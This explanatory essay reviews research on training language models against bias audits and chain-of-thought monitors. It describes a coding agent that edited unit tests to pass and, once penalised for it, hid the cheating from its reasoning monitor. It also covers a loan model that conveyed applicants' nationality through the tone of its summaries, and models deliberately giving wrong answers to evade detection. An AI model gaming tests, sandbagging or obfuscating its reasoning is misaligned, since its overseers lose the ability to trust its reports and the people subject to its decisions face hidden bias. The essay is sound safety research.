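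One solution is to stop rewarding the model for hiding its use of forbidden information. Ferreira and colleagues ran each prompt with and without the information. When the answers differed as expected if the model had used the information, they added a confession to the response before the reward model scored it, even if the response already contained one. Hiding the influence then earned no more reward than admitting it, and relying on the information lowered the reward either way.

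The method was tested on the algebra problems and on a task where the model chose "his" or "her" for a sentence that mentioned a profession. Training on the ordinary reward raised the share of responses that silently relied on a gender stereotype from 13.7% to 20.8%, and adding the confessions brought it down to 12.3%. On the algebra problems the corresponding figures were 24.8%, 27.2% and 23.6%, so the method prevented the increase caused by the reward but only slightly reduced the original rate. Someone must also name the influence in advance and produce a version of every prompt without it, which is much harder when the influence is a religion implied by a dozen details than when it is a solution in a book.

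### Choosing between versions and fixing what the audit flags

A developer might keep the audit out of training and use it only to choose which version of a model to release. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that this is much safer than training against the audit, and uses a thought experiment to show why. Suppose that 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as its developers intend, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Suppose also that any misaligned model needs only a slight change to pass. Training against the test would probably make that change, and the chance that a passing model is aligned would stay near 10%. If the developer instead trains without the test and discards every model that fails, 100 ideas produce 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models that pass, so a passing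 model has a 50% chance of being aligned.

The difference is that discarding a model does not alter the ones that remain. But it is expensive, because the developer would have to train between five and six models on average to get one that passes. It also works only if the candidates differ in whether they respond to the influence being audited. Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during a single training run, share nearly all their history. If all of them respond to religion, choosing among them cannot remove the influence.

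A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that training on a test may also raise the share of good models. It writes the result as

odds of aligned, given a pass = odds of aligned × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

In the thought experiment, the odds that a passing model is aligned are 1/9 × 9, or even. If training on the test made every model pass but raised the share of aligned models to 60%, the test would no longer distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones, but the developer would still be better off, with a 60% chance of an aligned model instead of 50%. The formula is correct, but it doesn't show whether the gain in alignment outweighs the loss of information from the test in practice. I expect the gain to be small for a bias audit that flags only unmentioned influences if a stock phrase is enough to pass.

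Selecting responses by score can also make an influence worse. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains that keeping the highest-scoring of several responses raises the rate of misalignment if higher-scoring responses are more likely to be misaligned, and lowers it if they are less likely to be. Ferreira and colleagues' pronoun task shows the harmful case without any training. Stereotyped answers rose from 56.7% with a single response to 72.4% when the reward model picked the best of 16. The gap between prompts that named a profession and prompts that said "person" grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while admissions rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

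Chance can also mislead a developer who compares many checkpoints. Suppose ten checkpoints all have the loan model's true gap of 3.7 points, and the developer audits each on a fresh set of 2,500 applications. With the flip counts used earlier, each result has a standard error of about 0.75 points, and the lowest of the ten will on average be about 2.6. That checkpoint would seem to have about a third less bias, although all ten have the same bias. Repeating the audit on new applications would expose the mistake, as long as the developer didn't use those results to choose the checkpoint.

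Developers can also respond to a flagged attempt without penalizing it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* lists several options, including leaving the attempt out of training and repairing the task that allowed the misbehavior. Leaving attempts out can still favor hidden influence. In the selection example, the developer did only this, and hidden influence came to dominate.

Repairing the task is safer because it can remove the reward for both open and hidden misbehavior. With the help of a monitor, Baker and colleagues noticed that a model was skipping the tests on its code. They fixed the bugs that made this possible, and the hacking rate quickly fell. A lender could similarly correct training examples in which religion predicts the rewarded decision. The model would then have no advantage in using religion, whether or not it said so.

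Some pressure remains because the team fixes only the problems someone notices. Baker and colleagues point out that hacks that leave no trace in the reasoning would keep earning reward and could gradually become more common. They call this pressure very small and found no empirical evidence of the effect.

Even rare penalties might matter if they always fall on the same kind of statement. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* considers a hypothetical based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which a grader with accidental access to the model's reasoning scored 1.5% of training attempts. If the model wrote about a misaligned goal in 0.1% of those attempts, and the grader marked down only these, it would penalize about 15 attempts in a million. The model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. Its score on a general test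 of monitorability would not change, because the rest of its reasoning would be as informative as before. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this unlikely but could not share their justification.

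## Training against a monitor that reads the reasoning

A grader applied by accident to 1.5% of training attempts puts very little pressure on a model's reasoning. Baker and colleagues tested what happens when developers apply that pressure deliberately in every attempt, by making a monitor's verdict part of the reward.

The researchers had good reason to think the monitor's verdict was useful. Access to an advanced OpenAI model's reasoning had raised their GPT-4o monitor's catch rate on two coding hacks from 60% to 95%. The rate rose from 40% to 93% for a hack that ended the program before all the tests had run, and from 80% to 97% for one that skipped tests. The model often wrote openly about what it was doing, and in one case its reasoning included the words "Let's hack".

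Baker and colleagues also published two of the monitor's misses. In both, the monitor identified the suspicious behavior but judged it acceptable, in one case because the model had also written some working code. A stricter prompt might fix misses like these, because the evidence was in the reasoning. Training on the monitor's verdict can produce misses where the reasoning no longer contains the evidence.

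### What the coding agent learned

For the training experiment, Baker and colleagues used a less advanced model and tasks that made cheating easy to measure. Each task gave the model a small codebase with some failing unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code does what it should. The model earned its reward if all the tests passed at the end. The prompt prohibited changing the tests, but the model could still change them.

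The researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed every test as the model had left them but failed at least one after the researchers undid the model's changes to the tests. This count is a lower bound, because a model could also write code that returns the expected answers without solving the problem, and that code would pass the original tests too. But when the researchers inspected the solutions, they found that editing the tests was the exploit the model learned most easily.

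GPT-4o was again the monitor, but this time it read only the model's reasoning, not its edits, because Baker and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of training on the reasoning.

The baseline model, trained first, earned its reward just by passing the tests. As training went on, it cheated more often and more openly. Halfway through, the monitor was catching nearly all of the cheating, although nobody had changed the monitor.

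A second model earned its reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor did not flag its reasoning. It solved more tasks honestly than the baseline throughout training, and it cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of cheating that the monitor caught fell to almost zero. In a published example, nothing in the reasoning suggests that the model is about to change a test.

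The following counts are invented, but they follow the same pattern.

| Out of 100 attempts | Rewarded for passing the tests | Rewarded for passing the tests without a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solutions | 30 | 50 |
| Cheating that the monitor flags | 59 | 1 |
| Cheating that the monitor does not flag | 1 | 29 |
| Failed attempts | 10 | 20 |

Cheating falls by half, from 60 attempts to 30. But flags fall from 59 to 1, so a developer who looked only at the monitor would conclude that cheating had almost disappeared, when undetected cheating had actually risen from 1 attempt to 29. The first model cheats more than the second, but its developer knows about the problem and can repair the tasks that allow it.

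Both halves of the result probably come from the same pressure: open cheating earned nothing, so honest solutions and hidden cheating both gained ground.

Baker and colleagues say that cheating this simple could succeed only because the monitor didn't see the model's actions. An edited test is plain evidence of cheating, so a monitor that saw the edit would have needed the reasoning much less. This limits what the experiment implies about coding agents, whose developers can monitor both actions and reasoning. It is less reassuring for loan decisions, because seeing that the model approved a loan adds very little information about why it did.

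Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, found a similar gap between the score and the behavior in an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it against automated measures of how early it settled on its answer. The median score ended at zero in all six runs, while the share of cheating solutions ranged from 9% to 94%.

Obfuscation may also spread beyond the tasks on which a model learned it. Zhou and Tao cite work by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) in which it carried over from one task to another, even though only the models' outputs were scored during training. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* also reports that training on outputs alone can cause obfuscation. If obfuscation generalizes, a lender who penalized mentions of religion might also make the model less likely to mention nationality or age, and an audit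 of religion alone would not detect the change.

### The early gain and the later turn

A developer could use the same monitor without training on it by having the model try again whenever the monitor flags an attempt. Baker and colleagues simulated this for both models at different stages of training. For each task, they drew up to 32 solutions and kept the first one the monitor accepted.

Early in training, the model trained against the monitor produced more honest solutions than the baseline, and its accepted solutions were no more likely to be cheats. About a quarter of the way through training, the share of that model's accepted solutions that were cheats began to rise quickly, while the baseline's share stayed low.

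By the middle of training, the baseline often failed to produce a single acceptable solution in 32 tries. If the monitor flagged 90% of a model's attempts at some task, and the attempts were independent, it would flag all 32 only about 3% of the time (0.9³² ≈ 0.03). At 98%, it would flag all 32 about half the time. So on many tasks, the baseline must have been cheating and writing about it in nearly every attempt.

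The model trained against the monitor could always produce something the monitor accepted. Retrying barely changed how often the model cheated, because the monitor now flagged almost nothing.

A developer has to choose between a system that often returns no answer and one that always answers, sometimes dishonestly. The first is expensive and annoying but much safer, because a missing answer is impossible to overlook.

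A developer who could measure cheating directly could stop training before obfuscation begins and keep the early improvement. Baker and colleagues could have done this because they built their tasks so that undoing the edits exposed the cheating. They warn that developers may have no such measure for more complex tasks, and so may not notice when a model starts to obfuscate.

A lender has one advantage, which is that it could repeat the audit with paired applications during training for any influence someone has thought to test. It could then watch for when the model's mentions of that influence start to fall faster than the influence's effect on its decisions.

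Baker and colleagues conclude that developers may need to avoid training the reasoning directly and accept a "monitorability tax", such as a slightly weaker or more expensive model. OpenAI later measured one form of this tax. A smaller model that reasons for longer can perform almost as well as a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computation.

Developers will often be tempted to train the reasoning directly, because shorter reasoning costs less to generate and reasoning that users can see has to comply with the same policies as the answers. Baker and colleagues suggest that a separate model could write a summary for users, so that developers wouldn't have to train the reasoning itself to comply with those policies.

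### Why it is harder to hide reasoning that a task requires

The main reply to these results is that they concern easy forms of misbehavior. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. If a task takes more steps than that computation allows, the model has to write some of them down and build on them. A model that stopped writing those steps would do worse at the task and lose reward, so training would discourage hiding them.

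*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2025 argument by Emmons and colleagues that distinguishes two kinds of task. When a model can answer without written reasoning, the reasoning may be a justification for an answer it had already reached, and it can leave out anything. Emmons and colleagues expect a monitor to be able to follow the reasoning when the model needs it to reach the answer. METR's finding that models almost never used its harder clues without leaving a trace fits this view.

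Models also used to be bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing it only in lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The models followed the instruction 0.1% to 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it.

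Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning. Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both reduced that control. In OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, it fell more than tenfold during this training. Telling the models that someone was monitoring them increased control only slightly.

This leaves open whether training could have taught these models to obfuscate. A model can follow an instruction about its reasoning only if it already has the skill to do so, whereas training changes the model until the rewarded kind of reasoning comes naturally. Nobody instructed the model in Baker and colleagues' experiment to hide anything. OpenAI similarly notes that a model's low control over its reasoning doesn't guarantee monitorability, because direct pressure on the reasoning could still make it harder to monitor.

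The reassuring numbers were also out of date within six months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, a safety report published with the model in September 2026, compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions about its reasoning (750 to 1,250 tokens long) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Length of math problem solved half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
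| Deliberate wrong answers that a monitor of the reasoning catches, when the model has instructions to avoid detection | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |
| Hard math problems solved in secret without detection | None | None |

The second row comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which cautions that the newer model may have seen some of the problems in training. Even so, the set of tasks a model can do without writing anything down seems to have grown considerably, and the protection that Emmons and colleagues describe is absent for any task in that set.

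The last two rows fit their argument well. For the third row, OpenAI told both models to do badly on a multiple-choice test about dangerous knowledge, which takes no working because they only have to pick wrong options. Both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. For the fourth, OpenAI chose math problems that Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and told the models to solve them secretly while doing a coding task. Sol almost completely failed some problems that it could usually solve when they were its only task. Astra solved them, but the monitor detected the hidden work every time.

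The two tests used different monitors, so their results are not quite comparable. The monitor that caught the secret math had access to everything the models did and checked for irrelevant math, while the one that missed the wrong answers had access only to the reasoning. But OpenAI also ran part of its everyday monitoring system, which has access to everything, on the wrong answers, and it caught almost none from either model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

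OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning in training. But Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, whereas OLMo's had decreased, and OpenAI is still investigating the increase. Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol when nobody had asked it to hide anything, mostly because it wrote shorter reasoning. On several tests, the difference largely disappeared when OpenAI compared longer reasoning of equal length. A developer who never trains against a monitor can therefore still end up with less reasoning to monitor, because the model needs to write less down.

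### Influences that need no written steps

The need for written reasoning probably offers the least protection against hidden bias. A model can favor an applicant because of a name without working anything out, so it should lose nothing by leaving the name out of its reasoning. This is an inference from how the tasks differ. Baker and colleagues trained a model against cheating on code, and OpenAI's tests concerned wrong answers and secret math problems, so neither measured what happens when training penalizes a model for mentioning a bias.

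Baker and colleagues report that their monitors were good at detecting complex hacks that took deliberate reasoning, but less effective with simple ones, such as formatting or stock phrases that a reward model happened to score highly. A preference for a formal tone, like the one the automated audit found in Google's Gemma models, seems to belong with the simple hacks.

A loan decision does take reasoning, because the model has to compare income with debts and weigh the credit history. One could therefore object that if religion affects the decision, it might also have to affect what the model writes. In response, Bürger and colleagues distinguish three ways written reasoning can be necessary. A model may need it to reach the answer at all. It may need it to take in a particular factor, such as a patient's sex. Or it may need sustained reasoning mainly about that factor. They expect monitoring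 to become reliable only in the last case, provided the reasoning is long enough and nobody has trained the model to disguise it.

Their experiments tested the first two cases on hard prediction problems, mainly with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one, the model had to choose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient. The researchers removed one fact at a time, sampled up to 2,000 chains of thought for each version of a case, and compared how often the model reached the correct diagnosis. From this they calculated

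R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

where p₁ is the rate of correct diagnoses with the fact included and p₀ is the rate without it. Suppose the model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't. Then R is 0.2, meaning that the patient's sex must have contributed to at least a fifth of the correct diagnoses. The other four fifths might have occurred anyway.

The monitorability score is the share of correct responses whose reasoning uses the fact, divided by R and capped at 1. Repeating the patient's details at the start does not count as using the fact. If only 1% of correct responses in this example used the patient's sex in their reasoning, the score would be 0.01 / 0.2, or 0.05. To ensure that the model needed its reasoning, Bürger and colleagues kept only the cases where it had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis if made to answer immediately.

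Even in these cases, the reasoning almost never used two facts, and their scores were close to zero. The patient's sex contributed to at least 19% of correct diagnoses, and a note about whether the patient might be taking thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, contributed to at least 24%. Sex and age also had low scores in a second medical task. The model needed to reason about the case, but it still did not mention everything that affected its conclusion.

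The researchers then checked whether the model considered the patient's sex only after finishing the rest of its reasoning. They took reasoning the model had written without knowing the patient's sex, cut it off where the model had settled on an answer, added the missing fact to the prompt and made the model answer. If the fact affected the answer only at the end, this should have reproduced its full effect. It reproduced about 7% of the effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine note.

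Most of the influence of the patient's sex therefore passed through the written reasoning, even though the reasoning did not mention it. The patient's sex must have changed how the model handled other facts. The same thing may have happened in the loan audit, where the janitor's income looked suspicious in one version and strong in the other.

A bias that affects a model's judgment is hard to detect for any monitor that reads one response at a time. Baker and colleagues imagine a hiring model that judges Sally to be the better candidate but recommends Tim because it is biased against women. If that judgment appears in the reasoning, a monitor can spot the contradiction. But if the bias affects the judgment itself, the reasoning will make Tim look like the better candidate and the recommendation will follow from it.

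Bürger and colleagues' results are limited as evidence about bias. A patient's sex is a legitimate consideration in many diagnoses, and they scored only its effect on correct answers. Nobody had trained the models not to mention it, so the experiment measures how much models leave out without such training. The largest model they tested had 31 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A model could also get a perfect score by always citing every fact as a factor, much as the stock disclaimer avoids a penalty for unmentioned influence.

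OpenAI found a similar pattern in Astra, a much more capable model, when it added a patient's opinion to health questions and measured how the answers changed. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning presented what looked like an independent justification, even when it was as long as Sol's. Astra's final answers nevertheless acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. In this case, a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed something the user might have read in the answer.

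However, some biases evidently do show in the reasoning, at least in models that wrote more of it than Astra does. The 13 evaluations that OpenAI published in December 2025 included some on gender and racial bias, and OpenAI found its models of the time very monitorable in general. It singled out one exception, a test called Scruples, which measures whether models adjust their moral judgments to please the user. Monitorability on that test was very low.

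OpenAI also recovered some of what the first round of reasoning had left out. After the model answered, researchers asked it a follow-up question, such as whether it had used a hint in a meaningful way, and gave the monitor the model's reasoning about that question. This improved detection, especially when the original reasoning was short. The model's reply to the user helped less than the reasoning behind it. A lender could ask the loan model about religion in the same way, but the method would be much less useful if the lender then trained the model on its responses.

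Training the loan model against a monitor would probably also help less than it did in Baker and colleagues' experiment. Their second model cheated less because the monitor could at first detect most of the cheating, whereas the loan model rarely mentions religion. Training on the few decisions that the monitor flagged would reduce religion's influence on the rest only if the model generalized from them.

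## How rewards on answers alone can change what the reasoning says

The usual advice for avoiding the obfuscation that Baker and colleagues found is to reward only answers and actions, not the reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI companies, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) against training the reasoning for any purpose other than better outputs and actions. OpenAI has committed to not directly optimizing the reasoning of its frontier models.

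Not every developer follows this advice. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* reviews how developers of openly released models describe their training, and finds that many don't mention whether their reward models are given the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's reward model for helpfulness was given only the outputs, but the one for harmlessness was given the reasoning too.

Developers who follow the advice can still make a model's reasoning less informative. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori and colleagues showed that penalizing bad outputs can make the reasoning look harmless even if the monitor that sets the penalty never sees the reasoning.

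### How a penalty on the answer reaches the reasoning

Suppose the lender shows customers the loan model's final explanation but not its reasoning, and penalizes any explanation that mentions religion. The model may learn a general habit of not mentioning religion. Because the same parameters produce the explanation and the reasoning, this habit can spread to the reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) raised this concern. It also pointed out that people who rate a model's answers may see its reasoning and let it affect their ratings. A reward model trained on those ratings could then pass on a preference for nice-looking reasoning, even if it is given only the answers.

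The reasoning can also change without any such habit. A model writes its answer after its reasoning, so the explanation in the answer is more likely to mention religion if the reasoning did. Reinforcement learning usually gives the whole response a single reward, so a high score reinforces the reasoning as well as the answer. Reasoning that doesn't mention religion is more often followed by an explanation that avoids the penalty, so it becomes more common.

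For example, suppose half of the model's chains of thought mention religion. The explanation that follows mentions religion 60% of the time if the chain of thought did, and 5% of the time if it didn't. Explanations get one point if they don't mention religion and zero if they do. If each kind of reasoning becomes more common in proportion to its average reward, the share of chains that mention religion falls from 50% to 30% after one round, 15% after two and 7% after three. This happens even though nobody has graded the reasoning, and religion may still affect the decisions as much as it did at the start. OpenAI later described a similar possibility, that a model may reach high-reward answers more easily if it avoids lines of reasoning that can lead to low-reward ones.

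Drori and colleagues tested a remedy for each problem. To stop the habit from spreading, they used separate models for the reasoning and the output, so training the output didn't change the parameters that produce the reasoning. To stop innocuous reasoning from getting credit for innocuous outputs, they applied the penalty only to the output's tokens, while the reward for doing the task still trained both parts. In the example above, the two kinds of reasoning would get equal credit, and the share that mentions religion would stay at 50%. They report that their remedies gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

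These remedies preserve evidence of an influence but do not remove the influence. They also address only the penalty, so if the task reward favors a hidden influence, that reward still affects the reasoning.

### When the model is rewarded only for being right

Much of the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models rewards correct answers and puts no penalty on wording. The evidence on how this affects the reasoning is mixed. OpenAI followed two of its frontier training runs and found that monitorability rose in the early steps and did not fall materially afterward. It cautions that these are only two runs and that much larger ones could turn out differently.

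Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found a similar early rise in two small open models rewarded only for accuracy and correct formatting. Their main score multiplies the share of influenced answers that a monitor catches by the share of other answers that it correctly clears. In the first 300 training steps, the best score rose by 0.06 to 0.17, depending on the training data. Over the next 500 steps, the change ranged from a gain of 0.09 to a loss of 0.04. The early figures are probably a little too high, because they use each run's best checkpoint and some of those will have scored well by chance.

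Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to a narrower range of responses and more attention to the prompt. They did not find that the answers depended on the reasoning more than before. This matters because a model can write clear reasoning that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured that dependence by cutting the reasoning short at successive points and checking how likely the model already was to give its final answer. If the answer was just as likely before the model had written anything, the reasoning made no difference to it. They also checked whether a second model gave the same answer when it saw only the reasoning as when it saw the question too.

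They trained Qwen2.5-3B, another small open model, separately on 40 tasks and based the reward on its final answer. The importance of the reasoning fell on 19 tasks, and its sufficiency for the second model fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where the reasoning mattered little after training, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well, so the model probably never needed the reasoning.

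Showing the model a small number of good worked examples before reinforcement learning improved both measures. Adding the measures to the reward also improved them, without any loss of accuracy, but this puts training pressure directly on the reasoning, contrary to the usual advice. Neither measure would necessarily expose a bias. Reasoning that makes a persuasive case against an applicant can determine the model's decision and lead another reader to the same one, even if the model would have written more favorably about an applicant of another nationality.

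### A summary that conveys nationality through its tone

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) produced almost exactly this result in *MONA*. They trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, to decide on loans in two steps. It first summarized the relevant factors in an application, then accepted or rejected the application from that summary alone. The researchers wanted nationality to play no part in the decision, so a frozen copy of the same model checked each summary and subtracted up to one point if the summary mentioned or hinted at nationality.

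They designed the data so that a model would earn less reward if it ignored nationality. They labeled applications "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then flipped a random 30% of the labels. Finally, they made every applicant labeled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labeled "reject" English. A decision earned one point if it matched the label and lost one if it didn't. Relying on income and expenses would match the label 70% of the time, for an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, whereas relying on nationality could earn the full point every time.

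With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored well above 0.4 while its penalty for mentioning nationality stayed below 0.002. The researchers then swapped the nationality in each application without changing anything else, including the label. A model that used only income and expenses would keep the same score after this swap, while one that relied entirely on nationality would drop from 1 point to −1. The trained model's score fell sharply, so nationality was affecting its decisions.

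The summaries conveyed nationality by describing the same facts differently. One applicant was a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 who wanted to borrow $5,000. When she was Welsh, the model wrote that she had a very low debt-to-income ratio and that the loan was small compared with her income. When she was English, it wrote that she had very little disposable income and that the loan was therefore still significant. In *Optimization around Control*, a talk about the experiment, Farquhar said that even a person would find this hard to detect without seeing the two summaries side by side.

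The reward for the decision was enough to create a hidden influence, and the monitor's penalty made little difference. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention it and still conveyed it through tone. Farquhar and colleagues think this is because the model tended not to mention nationality even before training, which affected what it tried and therefore what it learned.

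The audited loan model is more like this model than like Baker and colleagues' coding agent, which wrote openly about cheating until training penalized doing so. The loan model already omits religion from its reasoning in most of the decisions that religion changes. If its task reward favored using religion, it could learn to use religion more without having to learn to hide it.

The tone also affected a decision-maker that had not been trained with the model. Early in training, an unmodified copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash that was given the summaries made decisions that earned almost as much reward as the trained model's own. The summaries might have swayed a loan officer in the same way. Later the gap in reward widened, which suggests that the trained model had learned to write and read cues that an outside reader would partly miss.

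This was an unusually strong incentive. Nationality predicted the label perfectly, and since there were only two nationalities, the summary only had to convey which one it was. In a real dataset, using an applicant's religion might raise agreement with the labels from 70% to 72%. That would increase the average reward from 0.4 to 0.44, a gain one fifteenth as large as the one available to Gemini. The experiment shows that a decision reward can produce this kind of hidden influence, but it doesn't show how often a weaker incentive would produce it.

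### Cutting the reward between the steps

Farquhar and colleagues prevented the problem by rewarding the summary and the decision separately. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for a decision also trains the summary that precedes it. Under their method, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), only the monitor's score trains the summary, and only the reward for matching the label trains the decision. A summary that hints at nationality then gets no more reward than one that doesn't, so training doesn't favor it. The model trained this way scored about 0.4, and swapping the applicants' nationalities barely changed its score.

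Drori and colleagues' second remedy would not have been enough here. It keeps a penalty on the output from affecting the reasoning, but the task reward still affects it, and in this experiment the model learned to slant its summaries from the task reward.

The researchers wanted the lower score, since the extra reward came from using nationality. In other tasks, a lower score could be a problem. If a summary isn't rewarded for leading to good decisions, the model can't learn from those decisions which details to include, so someone has to judge in advance which details will be useful and reward the model for including them. This judgment is the "non-myopic approval" in the method's name. The model would also miss good strategies that its overseer didn't recognize as good. These problems were probably smaller in the loan experiment than they would be in other tasks, because Gemini could already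 write usable summaries and the only approval it needed was a check for nationality.

The approval also can't depend on how the decisions turn out. Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by having a frozen copy of the model make a decision from it and checking that decision against the label. The summaries began to convey nationality again. A lender who rewarded summaries for helping an independent loan officer agree with past decisions could run into the same problem. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) studies approval from trained classifiers, but in a simple grid game, so we can't infer from it how well they would work on loans.

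MONA also cannot prevent problems that arise within a single step. A chain of thought and its answer usually form one response with one reward, so a developer would have to separate them before using MONA. Farquhar and colleagues developed the method for future models whose strategies people may be unable to evaluate. They do not recommend it for current systems, where they consider better monitoring a more sensible first response.

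### Learning about monitoring from documents

A model's reasoning can become less informative even when no reward favors this. In a 2026 study, Haskins, Chughtai and Engels trained models to show an undesirable behavior, then trained one group on documents describing a monitor that looks for it and a control group on more documents about the behavior. Neither group saw examples of reasoning. In all eight models tested, the reasoning revealed the behavior less often after training on the documents about the monitor.

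The effect was small when a harder task required the model to work out its actions in writing. On that task, the monitor's detection fell by 7.4% on turns where one model carried out the undesirable behavior, compared with 22.5% on turns where it did not need to discuss that behavior. This fits the argument that reasoning is harder to hide when a task depends on it, but Haskins and colleagues did not test social biases.

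They also caution that their models read a much higher concentration of documents about monitoring than they would in ordinary training, and that their monitor was probably simpler than the best real ones. The models may have learned to avoid a topic without using what they had read about the monitor. They present the result as showing what can happen, not what is likely in today's models.

### Consequences for audits that score only decisions

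A bias audit could ignore the explanations and compare only the decisions. In the MONA experiment, this would have worked better than monitoring the summaries, since swapping nationalities exposed an influence that the monitor missed. But the auditor has to swap the nationality in the original application. A lender who tested only the second step would find no nationality in the summary to change, and could wrongly conclude that the decisions didn't depend on it.

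A model can also give two applicants the same decision for different reasons. If the teacher had earned $90,000, the model might have accepted both versions of her application while still describing the English applicant more doubtfully. An audit of decisions would record no difference. The doubtful tone could still affect the decision for an applicant closer to the borderline, or the interest rate if a loan officer used the summary to set it. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly* (2026) tests for this problem in credit decisions by matching applicants of similar merit from different demographic groups and checking whether the model's explanations are consistent.

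Scoring the text as well as the decision helps only if the score reflects the relevant difference. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) proposes training models to behave similarly when only demographic details change. It uses a reward model's scores as a stand-in for behavior because open-ended text is hard to compare directly. But two responses can get the same score and still differ in a way that matters. For example, the monitor in the MONA experiment gave the summaries almost no penalty, whatever their tone.

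Training on a decision-only audit adds another risk. If the loan model mentions religion mostly when religion sways its decision, rewarding it for deciding both versions of an application the same way will also make it mention religion less often. The developer could notice this by tracking how often the model mentions religion in pairs where its decision flips, without making those mentions part of the reward. This would not catch a model like Gemini in the loan experiment, which hardly mentioned nationality to begin with. To catch such a model, the developer would have to compare the two explanations in each pair, including pairs where both applicants got the loan.

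## Training a model to answer the same with and without a cue

A failed bias audit gives a developer most of what consistency training needs. If the audit used pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's religion, the developer can train the model to treat both versions alike. But the model may stop mentioning religion while religion still influences its decisions.

Imran and colleagues looked for this kind of hiding in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. They used cues in exam questions rather than loan applications, but their study is the closest existing test of whether training a model to pass an audit teaches it to hide what influences it.

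### What each method makes consistent

Chua and colleagues introduced bias-augmented consistency training, or BCT, in which the developer saves the original model's whole response to a question without a cue and trains the model to copy it when the cue is present. Training minimizes

loss = −log P(saved response | question with cue)

BCT needs no answer key, because the target is the model's own response. Chua and colleagues made the cue in their training data point to a random option, so it was sometimes right. They wanted the model's reasoning to be independent of the cue rather than opposed to it.

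They trained GPT-3.5 on one kind of cue, an answer suggested by the user. Before training, the suggestion made the model choose a particular wrong answer 23 percentage points more often. After training, the increase was 3 points. Across eight other kinds of cue, the average effect fell from 43 points to 27. Part of that second drop didn't depend on training with cues, since retraining the model on its own responses to ordinary questions lowered the average to 38.

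Activation consistency training, or ACT, works on the inside of the model. A language model represents each token as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. Irpan and colleagues (2025) trained models to have nearly the same activations with the cue as the original model had without it:

loss = average of ‖h(with cue) − h₀(without cue)‖²

Here h is the activations of the model in training, and h₀ is those of the original model. The average covers all layers and the tokens at the end of the prompt that are the same with and without the cue. ACT never scores a response, so it does not directly penalize mentioning the cue. But if the cue did not affect the activations, the model would have little to mention. Imran and colleagues expect ACT to discourage mentions for this reason, though they tested only BCT and a method of their own.

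That method, rate matching, compares only how often the model gives the cued answer. The developer samples many responses to the question with the cue and many without it. Call the shares that give the cued answer p and p_ref. Each response to the cued question then earns

reward = −(p − p_ref) × (T − p)

where T is 1 if the response gives the cued answer and 0 if it doesn't. For example, a model might give the cued answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% of the time without it. A response that gives the cued answer earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other response earns −0.35 × −0.4 = +0.14. The rewards change as training brings the rate down.

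| Rate with the cue (5% without it) | Reward for the cued answer | Reward for another answer |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.21 | +0.14 |
| 10% | −0.045 | +0.005 |
| 2% | +0.0294 | −0.0006 |

In the last row, the signs are reversed because the model gives the cued answer less often with the cue than without it. Rate matching therefore doesn't reward a model for avoiding an answer just because someone suggested it.

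The method also works without a cue-free version of the prompt. A lender could write the same application for applicants of several religions and train the model to move its approval rate for each religion toward the average. This would help if realistic applications nearly always reveal the applicant's religion.

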